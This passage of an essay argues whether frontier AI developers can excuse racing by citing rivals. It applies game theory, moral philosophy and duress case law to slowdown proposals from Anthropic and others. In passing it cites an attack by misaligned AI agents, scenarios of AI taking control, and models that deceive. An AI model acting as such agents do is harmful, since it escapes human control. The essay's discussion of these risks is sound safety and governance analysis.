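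The company went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said that the delay would last six weeks or more, that no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article on the announcement, adds that Anthropic was moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

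Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are close together. By his estimates, six weeks is perhaps half of the lead one American company might have over another, but no more than a quarter of the American lead over China. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the delay also gives up more progress than it would have then. If another American company overtakes Anthropic during the delay, that will show that waiting set Anthropic back, but not that a more dangerous builder has taken the lead.

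Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will punish any delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, particularly as the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and may have been recovering.

### Fourteen days or ninety

The most disputed part of the announcement was a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers can still use the new model for safety and security work, and they can still use older models to improve capabilities, so the wait probably delays the next model by less than 14 days.

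In the same essay, Amodei suggested that a law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of how hard it is for AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. If investors are the reason, the shorter wait protects the company from a commercial loss, which is not the kind of threat that excuses its conduct. If Anthropic is worried about being overtaken by a worse developer, it should be able to say who would overtake it during the extra 46 to 76 days and why that would be dangerous.

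Häggström thinks the offer is absurdly small. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that no progress happens during each wait. On these assumptions, six 14-day waits would delay the catastrophe by 84 days, and the waits Amodei wants in law would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

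He also rejects the idea that a longer wait should depend on competitors. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. This is persuasive if the developer is well ahead, because a delay would then postpone the danger until someone else caught up. It is less persuasive if a rival would reach the same point on the same day. Even then, the developer would not be the one that caused the disaster, though people disagree widely about how much that matters.

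Anthropic defends the wait as an experiment and a first step. Amodei says that the company may lengthen it over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. This defence has some merit, because two weeks gives staff some time to study a model before it helps to design the next one, and a company that has tried the rule can tell legislators how it works in practice. Looking at the company's wider record, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

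Calling the 14-day waiting period a small first step still does little to explain why it was not longer. Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least 42 days at the same time, so it could evidently bear a delay close to the 46 days that a 60-day waiting period would have added. The comparison is not exact, because the pretraining delay happens once and the waiting period would recur with every frontier model. But Anthropic could have tried 60 days once and shortened the wait if a rival took dangerous advantage of it.

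The length of a wait may also be the wrong thing to argue about. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote after the August pause that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Anthropic's pretraining delay and OpenAI's September pause both come closer to this than the 14-day rule, because the companies tied the restart to whether they were satisfied with their safeguards. The weakness is that each company judges its own safeguards.

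### From weeks to a year

After 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can plausibly claim that it can't slow down at all. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but both are still among the leading developers. A partial slowdown lasting weeks was therefore a way out that they knew about and could take with reasonable safety. Duress excuses only what the threat forces someone to do. A driver forced to take robbers to the bank isn't excused for helping to empty the safe. Likewise, a developer under real pressure should still slow down as much as it safely can.

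A year-long stop would be much riskier than these figures suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic kept some training going, moved staff to other useful work and went on selling their existing models. They also slowed parts of their work at about the same time in the summer, so neither had to compete with its closest rival working at full speed. OpenAI paused to fix particular problems, so investors and employees could expect work to resume.

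Stopping for twice as long would probably do a developer more than twice the harm. For the first few weeks it would still have an up-to-date model to sell. After several months, if Amodei is right about how close the American companies are, its competitors would have better ones. Customers would start to leave, and researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems might follow. We would learn only then whether Anthropic is right that a responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and whether the company that replaced it was more careless.

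A developer can start slowing down before it settles all this. It can extend a delay by a few weeks at a time, watch what its rivals do, and resume if a more reckless company is about to overtake it. Anthropic has kept the option of doing this in January, when it must decide whether to start training its next model.

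## Does a way out count if rivals must agree to it?

A developer that can safely slow down for a few weeks may still be unable to stop alone for a year. If every company near the front stopped for the same year, a less careful one could not take the lead, and customers would have no newer model to switch to. But a developer cannot order its rivals to stop, so it may argue that a joint slowdown was never a way out for it.

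This argument fails to distinguish an escape from a step towards one. The escape is a slowdown that all the leading developers keep to, which no single company can bring about. But any developer can make that slowdown more likely without anyone else's consent, for example by proposing terms, saying publicly that it would accept them, or letting inspectors in.

Suppose that criminals are forcing two captives to forge banknotes in a building whose fire door opens only with two keys, and each captive holds one. If one puts a key in the lock and calls to the other, who refuses to come, the captive who called has no way out. If neither ever tries, each can truthfully say afterwards that one key would not have opened the door, but it would be odd to accept that excuse from both of them.

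Courts do not rule out an escape just because it depends on somebody else's choice. Going to the police works only if the police decide to help, and the dispute about Hudson and Taylor was over how much the police would have helped. Rivals are less promising than the police, since they have no duty to protect anyone and are the source of the threat. A developer can't assume either that they will agree or that they will refuse.

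Asking for a slowdown does not stop anybody from racing, so a developer that doesn't ask has not refused an escape the way a getaway driver does by staying in an unguarded car. But this still weakens its excuse, because a reasonable company that had never asked for a slowdown would not conclude from its rivals' silence that there was no way out. Not asking also casts doubt on whether the developer races because it fears its rivals.

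If a developer makes a sincere offer and its rivals refuse, it doesn't have this way out and is still excused for now. If it makes no offer but they would have accepted one, the excuse fails. The hardest case is a developer that makes no offer to rivals who would have refused anyway. It arguably had no escape, so its racing may be excusable, but we can still blame it for not asking, just as a lifeguard who ignores a swimmer's cries is at fault even if nobody could have reached the swimmer in time.

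### Two labs

How close a joint slowdown is depends on what each developer would do if the others really slowed. Imagine two equally advanced labs that must each choose to slow or to race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers here are invented, and show how good each outcome is for one lab:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the lab assigns to its rival slowing. If the lab slows, its expected payoff is 4p, because it gets 4 when the rival slows and nothing when the rival races. If it races, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or race will therefore race, since racing is worth 2.5 and slowing only 2. If it puts the chance of the rival slowing at 80%, slowing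 is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Two labs in this position can get stuck racing even though both would rather slow together. The race excuse is most sympathetic here, because each lab really is afraid of being the only one to slow. But a single lab's offer also helps most here, because mistrust is the only obstacle. If a credible offer raised each lab's estimate of the chance that the other would slow from 50% to 80%, both would slow without anyone having to pay or punish them.

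Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a lab that kept going while its rival waited could take over the market. Racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even a lab certain that its rival will slow does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the AI race.

An agreement that changes the payoffs can solve a prisoner's dilemma, though more trust doesn't. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other lab slows would lower that payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the game back into a stag hunt. A penalty of 3 on any lab that races, whatever its rival does, would make slowing the better choice in every case. A lab that slowed would get 4 instead of 2 if its rival also slowed, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival raced.

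Both labs prefer slowing together to racing together in either game, so both have a reason to want an agreement, but what a lab needs to propose depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a sincere offer and some way of checking that both labs slow down may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would have reason to break a purely voluntary pledge, so to take a real step towards an escape it would have to ask for penalties that also applied to itself, probably through a law.

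The payoffs cover everything a lab cares about, including money and the safety of the world. A developer that races only because it fears a less careful rival is therefore in a stag hunt.

Anthropic's stated readiness to pause if others do fits a stag hunt, while its warning about cheating fits a prisoner's dilemma. Both statements could be true if the company cares more about safety than its investors do, or if it trusts itself more than its rivals. A lab that would prefer to slow down still needs penalties if its rival would cheat, because without them it has little reason to trust the rival's promise.

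### What checking can do

In a stag hunt, verification provides most of what labs need to coordinate a slowdown. A lab that can see its rival slowing doesn't have to guess what the rival will do, and the rival has no incentive to cheat. Verification also limits the damage if the rival races, because the lab that slowed finds out quickly and can start again. Suppose this raises the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1.5 and changes nothing else. Slowing is then worthwhile for the lab if the chance that its rival will slow is above one in three, instead of two in three.

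In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that sees proof that its rival has slowed learns only that it can now get 5 by racing. Checking helps if cheating has consequences, such as a fine or the rival's return to racing. Suppose the race continues for many rounds, and a lab that cheats gets 5 for one round before its rival notices and both go back to racing for 2 each. After two rounds the cheating lab has 7, while a lab would have 8 if both had kept the agreement and received 4 per round. The gap grows by 2 with every further round.

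Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the rival took three rounds to notice, the cheat would stay ahead until the fifth. If those undetected rounds were enough to build an AI that could carry on the research by itself, the race might be over before cheating had left the cheat worse off.

Felstead cites a 2023 open letter as evidence that appeals achieve little. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that the others would follow. That would explain the result if the labs were in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would have ignored the letter even if they had been confident that the others would pause.

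According to Felstead, Anthropic has said that a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. One company cannot meet all these conditions alone, but it can publish terms it would accept and let outsiders inspect its training before its rivals do the same.

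### What makes cooperation likelier

The rule for comparing slowing with racing comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019). All three worked at OpenAI, and they published the paper more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

They identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. One is trust, which is p in the example, and the others correspond to the four payoffs: a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller prize for being the only one to defect, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. For example, if the payoff from racing together were 1 instead of 2, a lab in the stag hunt would need only an even chance that its rival would slow to justify slowing too. Frightening incidents should therefore make a joint slowdown easier to reach if they frighten both labs.

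Askell and colleagues expected a close race to make cooperation harder, because each company near the front gains more by pressing ahead while the others hold back. Amodei estimates that American developers are within a few months of each other, which is discouraging. Disagreement about the risks makes cooperation harder still, since careful companies will expect careless ones to cheat. A company can give another a reason to trust it by visibly trusting that company first, though withdrawing trust invites the same response. Repeated dealings usually help too, but Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

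The paper is theoretical, and its authors admit that the model is simple. Real companies can cooperate to varying degrees, and may not know whether a rival has kept a vague agreement. The paper also defines "cooperating" as maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on research, which is a much smaller commitment than joining a pause.

Askell and colleagues compare two older industries. The American chemical industry runs a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, and the nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out inspections. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose serious penalties. If AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will probably need similar oversight.

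### "Won't" and "can't"

A developer might argue that the industry will never slow down together, and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The philosopher David Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that there is no such duty, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that someone can't do a thing from the fact that they won't. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), he remarks that he is not going to dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could.

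Estlund also has an answer for a developer that says it is under too much pressure to bring itself to slow down. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) describes Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to make himself do anything else. Bill has no phobia or compulsion. Estlund counts a person as able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up, so Bill is able to dispose of his rubbish properly and still has a duty to do so. That remains true of each person even if Nina, Kim and the whole human race have the same excuse.

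Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails against people whom human nature itself prevents from acting. Even if that is right, a company's eagerness to please its investors is hardly part of human nature, and it is no better an excuse when five companies share it.

Estlund's distinction counts more against the industry than against a willing developer. If all the labs tried to slow down and kept trying, they would succeed, so each unwilling lab's refusal is a "won't" rather than a "can't". A willing lab cannot overcome its rivals' refusal by trying harder, so it can truthfully say that it can't bring about a joint slowdown, but not that it can't offer to join one.

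Should a developer treat predictable failings as fixed facts when it decides what to do? Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter explored a similar problem in 1986. In their example, a journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline. They defend actualism, which judges an option by what the person would actually do after choosing it. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, because he could accept and then write the review.

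Under actualism, a developer that expects to break any agreement it signs may, like Procrastinate, be wise to decline, but it cannot offer its own cheating as proof that it had no way out. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter also hold that Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation and write the review. He cannot both decline and accept, but he can still do everything he ought. His reason for declining is that he would not write the review, and that reason would disappear if he accepted and wrote it. So his bad habits may make it wise to decline, but that does not excuse the habits.

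The encyclopedia entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* explains that the dispute is about an agent's own free actions. A rival's behaviour is not one of these, so a developer may reasonably treat it as a fact about the world. But Jackson and Pargetter judge options "in terms of what agents would do were they to adopt them", as quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). Applying their approach to an offer means predicting what rivals would do after receiving it. How rivals behave when nobody has made them an offer is weaker evidence.

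### Whose duty is it?

Estlund has another example that fits two racing labs well. A patient will die without an operation in which Slice must cut and Patch must stitch. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the death will be agonising. Each surgeon will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because Patch won't stitch, and Patch will have no wound to stitch. Neither seems to have broken a duty, yet it seems wrong that they leave the patient to die.

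Estlund proposes what he calls a plural requirement. Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, and Slice must cut if Patch will stitch. They ought to do both, but this requirement doesn't fall on either of them individually. If no other moral considerations applied, each lab could race without doing wrong for as long as the other raced.

This puzzle comes from a general objection to the claim that AI developers have a duty to slow down together. Only someone who can consider a duty and act on it can have one. A company can do that because it has a board and a way of making decisions. The developers as a group have neither, so if the duty belongs to the group, nobody seems to have it.

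The philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts the premise but thinks that each member can still have a duty. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she argues that when only an organised group could do some good and no such group exists, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming it. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to act. Her book *Group Duties* (2019) describes the individuals' duties a little differently. According to *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, a commentary on the book, each member must either take steps that respond to the others and aim at getting the group to act, or express willingness to do so. Slice, for example, could telephone Patch before leaving for the golf course. If neither of them calls, each has failed to do something they could easily have done alone.

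Some philosophers think Collins concedes too much when she claims that a group needs a way of making decisions before it can have duties. Anne Schwenkenbecher, who has long argued that people can hold duties jointly without being organised, suggests in *The Epistemology of Group Duties* looking first at what the members know. When a friend of hers fell badly on a trail ride, she and the only other rider both stopped at once. The leading developers are in some ways more like those riders than like strangers. They know who the others are, and since the nine hours of endorsements in September 2026 each has known that the others say they favour a slower pace. A developer has something to do whether the duty begins with the group or with its members.

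Such a duty is also easier to assign to an AI company than to the individuals philosophers usually discuss. Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, defends a duty to "act together with motivated others" on climate change, as far as one can without unreasonable sacrifice. She has to answer the objection that one person's efforts make no difference to a global problem. That objection is much weaker for one of a handful of frontier developers. Cripps also points out that people in influential positions, such as the chief executive of a large company, can often achieve more than others with the same personal sacrifice.

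Cripps argues that motivated people should work with those who are already willing, without waiting for everyone else, and adjust as circumstances change. Two or three developers could therefore begin working out terms before the reluctant ones joined. Because the duty is limited to reasonable cost, a company need not ruin itself for an agreement. Talks and inspections have drawbacks too, including the risk of exposing trade secrets and the antitrust problem, but they would harm a company much less than stopping alone for a year.

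An offer counts for little unless the developer means it. Goodin argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* that other people's unwillingness excuses you only if you would do your part if they did theirs. Otherwise a group of unwilling people could all excuse one another. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas (2015) imagines a tow-truck company whose workers care so little that none of them checks whether the others would do their jobs.

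Aas thinks that people who fail to do their part escape blame only if they have reasonable doubts about whether the others will act, and are ready to act themselves if those doubts go away. In his example, only the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula can remove him, and no guard can do it alone. They cannot plot together because people are watching them, and a failed attempt would be disastrous for whoever began it. Of the guards who do nothing, those who are ready to join the others have done nothing wrong, but those who would hold back even if the others acted are to blame.

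On this view Slice and Patch are both at fault, because each would go golfing whatever the other did. That seems a better answer than a requirement that binds nobody, since it identifies what each surgeon did wrong. The view also implies that developers must do more than Caligula's guards. A guard may keep his willingness to himself, because revealing it could get him killed. A developer can announce its willingness in a press release, and it should, because its rivals can't respond to an intention they don't know about.

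Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, goes further and argues that a person can have a reason to do their part in something the group ought to do even if the others are unwilling to do theirs. For a developer, that would be a reason to slow down even while its rivals raced. The fear that a worse developer would take the lead might outweigh this reason, but it is a poor reason for not offering to slow down if rivals do too, because such an offer doesn't put anyone else in the lead.

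Thomas Hobbes reached a similar position in *Leviathan* (1651) without assuming that people care about each other. He imagined people without a government, each free to do whatever seemed necessary to survive. His first law of nature is that everyone ought "to endeavour peace, as far as he has hope of obtaining it", and that people may use every advantage of war only when they cannot obtain peace.

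Hobbes did not expect anyone to disarm alone, because someone who kept every promise when nobody else did would only make himself "a prey to others". His second law is to give up as much freedom as others will give up too, so far as peace and self-defence require. In his view, we must always want peace, but we need act on that wish only when we have enough security that others will do the same. Someone who has that security and still refuses is seeking war. A developer that kept racing after its rivals had verifiably slowed would be in that position. Hobbes also thought that promises between enemies were weak until some power could punish those who broke them, which is the right worry to have in a prisoner's dilemma.

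Hobbes's first law of nature applies only where there is some hope of peace, and he does not say how much hope is enough. A developer cannot show that there is no hope by pointing out that its rivals are racing, because rivals who had never received a serious offer of a coordinated slowdown would be racing whether or not they would accept one.

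## Testing the claim that trying would be futile

A developer that admits it never made its rivals a serious offer can still argue that any offer was bound to fail. Courts hear this futility argument from prisoners and drug couriers who say that asking the guards or the police for help would have been useless. Judges sometimes accept it, but they usually want evidence.

### What counts as evidence

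In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), Marsha Lovercamp and a fellow inmate escaped from the California Rehabilitation Center and got as far as a hayfield a few yards away. They had been at the center for about two and a half months, and they said that throughout that time a group of other inmates had demanded sex and threatened violence if they refused. They had complained to the staff several times, and the staff had done nothing. On the day of the escape, 10 or 15 of the group confronted them, a fight followed, and the group told them it would see them again. The trial judge would not let the jury hear this account, and the jury convicted them.

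The California Court of Appeal reversed Lovercamp's conviction and set out when a prisoner may plead necessity for an escape. The prisoner must face a specific threat of death, sexual attack or serious injury in the immediate future, must use no violence against staff or bystanders, and must report to the authorities on reaching safety. The prisoner must also have had no time or opportunity to go to court, and either no time to complain or "a history of futile complaints" showing that complaining would not help. Lovercamp's complaints met this last condition, although a jury still had to decide whether to believe her.

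The California judges also described a Missouri prisoner named Green, whom other inmates had repeatedly raped. When he tried to complain, the staff told him to fight, submit or go over the fence. Later a group threatened to come to his cell that night, and he escaped without telling anyone. The Missouri Supreme Court rejected his defence, partly because he had had several hours to report the new threat. One judge dissented, arguing that Green's earlier experience had shown that complaining was pointless. The dissent seems right, because the people who could have helped Green had already refused.

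Evidence that trying would be futile can also come from someone other than the person claiming it. A Michigan prisoner named Harmon never reported the inmates who beat him because he feared reprisals. A deputy warden confirmed that his fear had some basis, and an appeal court held that a jury should have considered his duress defence.

The courier in *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984) had much less evidence to rely on. Juan Manuel Contento-Pachon drove a taxi in Bogotá. A passenger named Jorge offered him a driving job, but the job was actually to swallow balloons of cocaine and fly to the United States. When he refused, Jorge threatened to have his wife and three-year-old child killed. He swallowed 129 balloons. He did not go to the police in Bogotá because he believed drug traffickers paid them, and he thought the police in Panama, where his plane stopped, were just as corrupt. At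 customs in Los Angeles he agreed to an X-ray, which revealed the balloons.

The trial judge excluded his defence because he could have gone to the police or fled. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed two to one. It held that a jury should decide whether someone in his position might believe some police were informants for the traffickers. A jury might also think it unreasonable to expect him to give up his job and move his family beyond the traffickers' reach.

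This was a limited victory. The majority acknowledged that the same evidence could support a conviction, and the dissenting judge pointed out that Contento-Pachon had had weeks to seek help and had never tried. But if he had reported Jorge to an officer who was an informant, his family could have been killed. It makes sense to ask for less evidence of futility when the attempt is so dangerous. Proposing a slowdown to other AI companies carries no comparable danger, so a developer that never tried should need better evidence of futility than Contento-Pachon had.

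The clearest statement of the rule comes from a protest case, *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). George Taylor, a minister, had protested on a railway line against trains carrying coal and oil. The Washington Supreme Court held that a legal alternative is reasonable only if it would be effective, rejecting a lower court's view that there are always reasonable legal alternatives to breaking a constitutional law. A defendant can put the question to a jury by offering evidence that he tried the alternative, had no time to try it, or had a history of futile attempts. Taylor had written to both of his senators, delivered petitions, lobbied the city council and worked on a local ballot initiative. The court contrasted him with a man who feared for his life after a shooting but neither called the police nor showed that calling them would have been futile.

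A person who pleads futility therefore needs evidence, which usually comes from earlier attempts. A developer's best evidence would be a specific offer that its rivals turned down. A general belief that its rivals are greedy or reckless is closer to Contento-Pachon's opinion of the police, and the developer doesn't face the danger that made his silence understandable.

### How small a chance is worth taking?

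A 5% chance of reaching an agreement is not a safe avenue of escape. A developer with no better option may still have an excuse for racing, but failing to seek an agreement may be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% without an agreement and 6% with one, and that a developer's attempt has a 5% chance of bringing the agreement about. The attempt would then lower the expected risk by 5% of 4 percentage points, or 0.2 points. Suppose it also adds 0.01 points to the risk, perhaps because it takes up the time of people who would otherwise work on safety. The expected reduction in risk is still 20 times the increase.

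In general, trying is worthwhile if

chance of success × reduction in risk > cost of trying.

If success would bring a reduction of 4 points and trying has a downside of 0.01 points, the break-even chance of success is 0.01 ÷ 4, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. On these numbers, a developer would have to be more than 99.75% sure of failure to claim that trying would be futile, so thinking that an attempt probably won't work is not enough.

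The value of an attempt depends on how much the developer changes the chance of an agreement. If an agreement had a 20% chance without its help and a 22% chance with it, the attempt would be worth 2% of 4 points, or 0.08 points. Some agreements could also do harm, for instance by restraining careful companies and leaving careless ones unrestrained. If the attempt had a 5% chance of producing the good agreement and a 10% chance of producing a bad one that raised the risk by 1 point, its value would fall from 0.2 points to 0.1.

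The harm from an attempt could also be much greater than 0.01 points. If it were 0.3 points, an attempt would need a 7.5% chance of success, and this one would not be worth making. The harm might be that large if the developer slowed down during the talks and a more reckless rival caught up, if it lost leverage by revealing too early that it would accept weak terms, or if the talks delayed other safety work by tying up its senior staff for months.

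Most of these drawbacks depend on how the developer makes the attempt. If it offers to slow down only when its rivals do, it need not fall behind while they consider the offer. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He gave no figures, but someone who believes both claims should be very hard to persuade that an attempt isn't worth making.

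The chance of success is the hardest number to estimate, and a developer that would rather carry on has a motive to guess low. It therefore helps to see how an earlier prediction of this kind turned out.

### The January forecast

Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". One reason was that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone with enough data and computing power will find it. His main reason was that authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

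Less than eight months later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival companies agreed within hours. Opinion had been shifting for some time. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In July, Axios reported that Altman had said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

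These events count against the January forecast if we take it to mean that nobody who mattered would support a slowdown. A developer that said nothing because it thought the chance of such support was below one in 400 would have made a bad mistake.

They do not show that a slowdown will happen. Berkowitz wrote the next day that it remained to be seen whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant and then follow through. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that in early November Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, though a change of course in September would barely have shown by then. They also do not refute Amodei's main argument, since no authoritarian government was among those who agreed.

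But that argument supports only a weaker conclusion. If authoritarian states will not stop, the democracies cannot safely slow down by more than their lead, though they can still use some of it. Amodei made much the same point in September, when he wrote that the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow. In November he still thought that stopping or pausing was infeasible, but he no longer said this about slowing.

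He gives two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned AI agents might do. So the January forecast may have been more reasonable when he made it than it looks now. But predictions about what other people will refuse can go out of date quickly, especially after a frightening incident, and a developer that relied on one in January had good reason to check again in August. One failed forecast doesn't prove that pessimists are always wrong, but it suggests that asking people what they would agree to is more reliable than trusting a chief executive who is confident they would refuse.

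### The 2023 letter

Pessimists can point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which never happened. Felstead blames a lack of trust between the labs, but the labs may just have thought a pause was a bad idea. Amodei says that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Even Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei is, writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the letter was a mistake and that he said so at the time.

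If the labs ignored the letter for this reason, its failure is weak evidence that seeking a slowdown now would be futile. Amodei describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong, so his objection to a pause in 2023 does not apply to a pause now.

The letter is also strange evidence for a developer to cite. Lovercamp complained to the staff, who did nothing, but in 2023 the labs were the ones who received the signatories' request to pause and did nothing about it. If a developer was training large models at the time and now cites the letter as proof that pauses never happen, its evidence is partly its own refusal to pause. It could answer that it would have paused if the others had, but then we would want to know whether it told them so.

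The letter shows that a public appeal, even one with tens of thousands of signatures, may not be enough to stop the labs, which is a good reason not to rely on another one. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if one leading developer offered to slow down on condition that the others did the same.

### Predictions that help themselves come true

In a passage from his January essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei called the idea that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". People who are sure of disaster may stop trying to prevent it. The belief that nobody will slow down can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

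In the stag hunt, a lab will slow only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will slow too. Suppose one lab puts that chance at 70%. Slowing is worth 2.8 to it and racing 2.7, so it is barely willing to slow. Then its rival's head announces that slowing is untenable. The first lab's estimate drops to 50%, so it races. The rival's head can cite this as proof that the prediction was right. Nobody has lied, but both labs might have slowed without the announcement.

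A developer can do the same damage by racing, as Mowshowitz complains Anthropic has done. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He blames the current danger on a few lightly regulated companies competing for customers and investors, and points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rival that sees the leader pulling away has little reason to believe that the leader wants to slow down.

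When a developer judges whether seeking an agreement would be futile, it should therefore leave out any pessimism it has caused. If a prisoner persuades everyone on the wing that complaining is useless, he can't use the lack of successful complaints as evidence. The developer should instead estimate how likely an agreement would be if it stopped predicting failure and made an offer. This change may make little difference if the developer is a small company, but it could make a large difference if it is one of the leaders. That seems to have happened in September, when Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within about an hour, after staying out of earlier industry-wide calls.

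It would be wrong to ask chief executives to pretend to be hopeful. But a chief executive can honestly say, "I doubt that our rivals will agree, but we would slow down if they did." Unlike calling a slowdown untenable, this gives rivals some reason to think that the company would slow, which is what they most need to know.

### When one offer may make no difference

Even an offer that helps a little may seem pointless if the result depends on several companies. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with shoppers and voters. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25th sale. Most customers have no effect on the next order. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average each purchase leads to one more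 chicken being ordered.

The same reasoning applies to developers if an agreement needs a minimum number of signatures. Suppose that at least four of the five leading developers must sign, and that four of them each have a 50% chance of signing, independently of the rest. The fifth developer's signature decides whether the agreement takes effect if exactly three of the others sign, which has a 25% chance. If each of the others has only a 10% chance of signing, the figure falls to 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.36%, which is still above the break-even chance of 0.25% in the earlier example. In practice the companies watch one another, so one signature may also make the next more likely.

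Julia Nefsky objected in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that not every case has a trigger like the butcher's. Some results build up gradually, and no single act need be decisive. Public concern about AI is probably like this. *Pacing the Frontier* received 1,171 signatures from employees of AI companies, and it is hard to believe that the 600th changed anything by itself. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He could be right about that even if the statement would have had the same effect without him.

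In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result as long as the result might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way. An offer to slow down meets this condition if the developers might fail to reach an agreement partly because too few of them offer to slow down. A developer can then have a reason to make the offer even if it cannot identify a scenario in which its own offer is decisive.

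Nefsky's condition also means that nobody has to make a truly hopeless gesture. If the developers will never agree, however many of them make offers, another offer does not help. The Washington Supreme Court gives the example of a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a snowstorm. The hiker could in theory have lobbied beforehand to change the trespass law, but no sensible court would require that.

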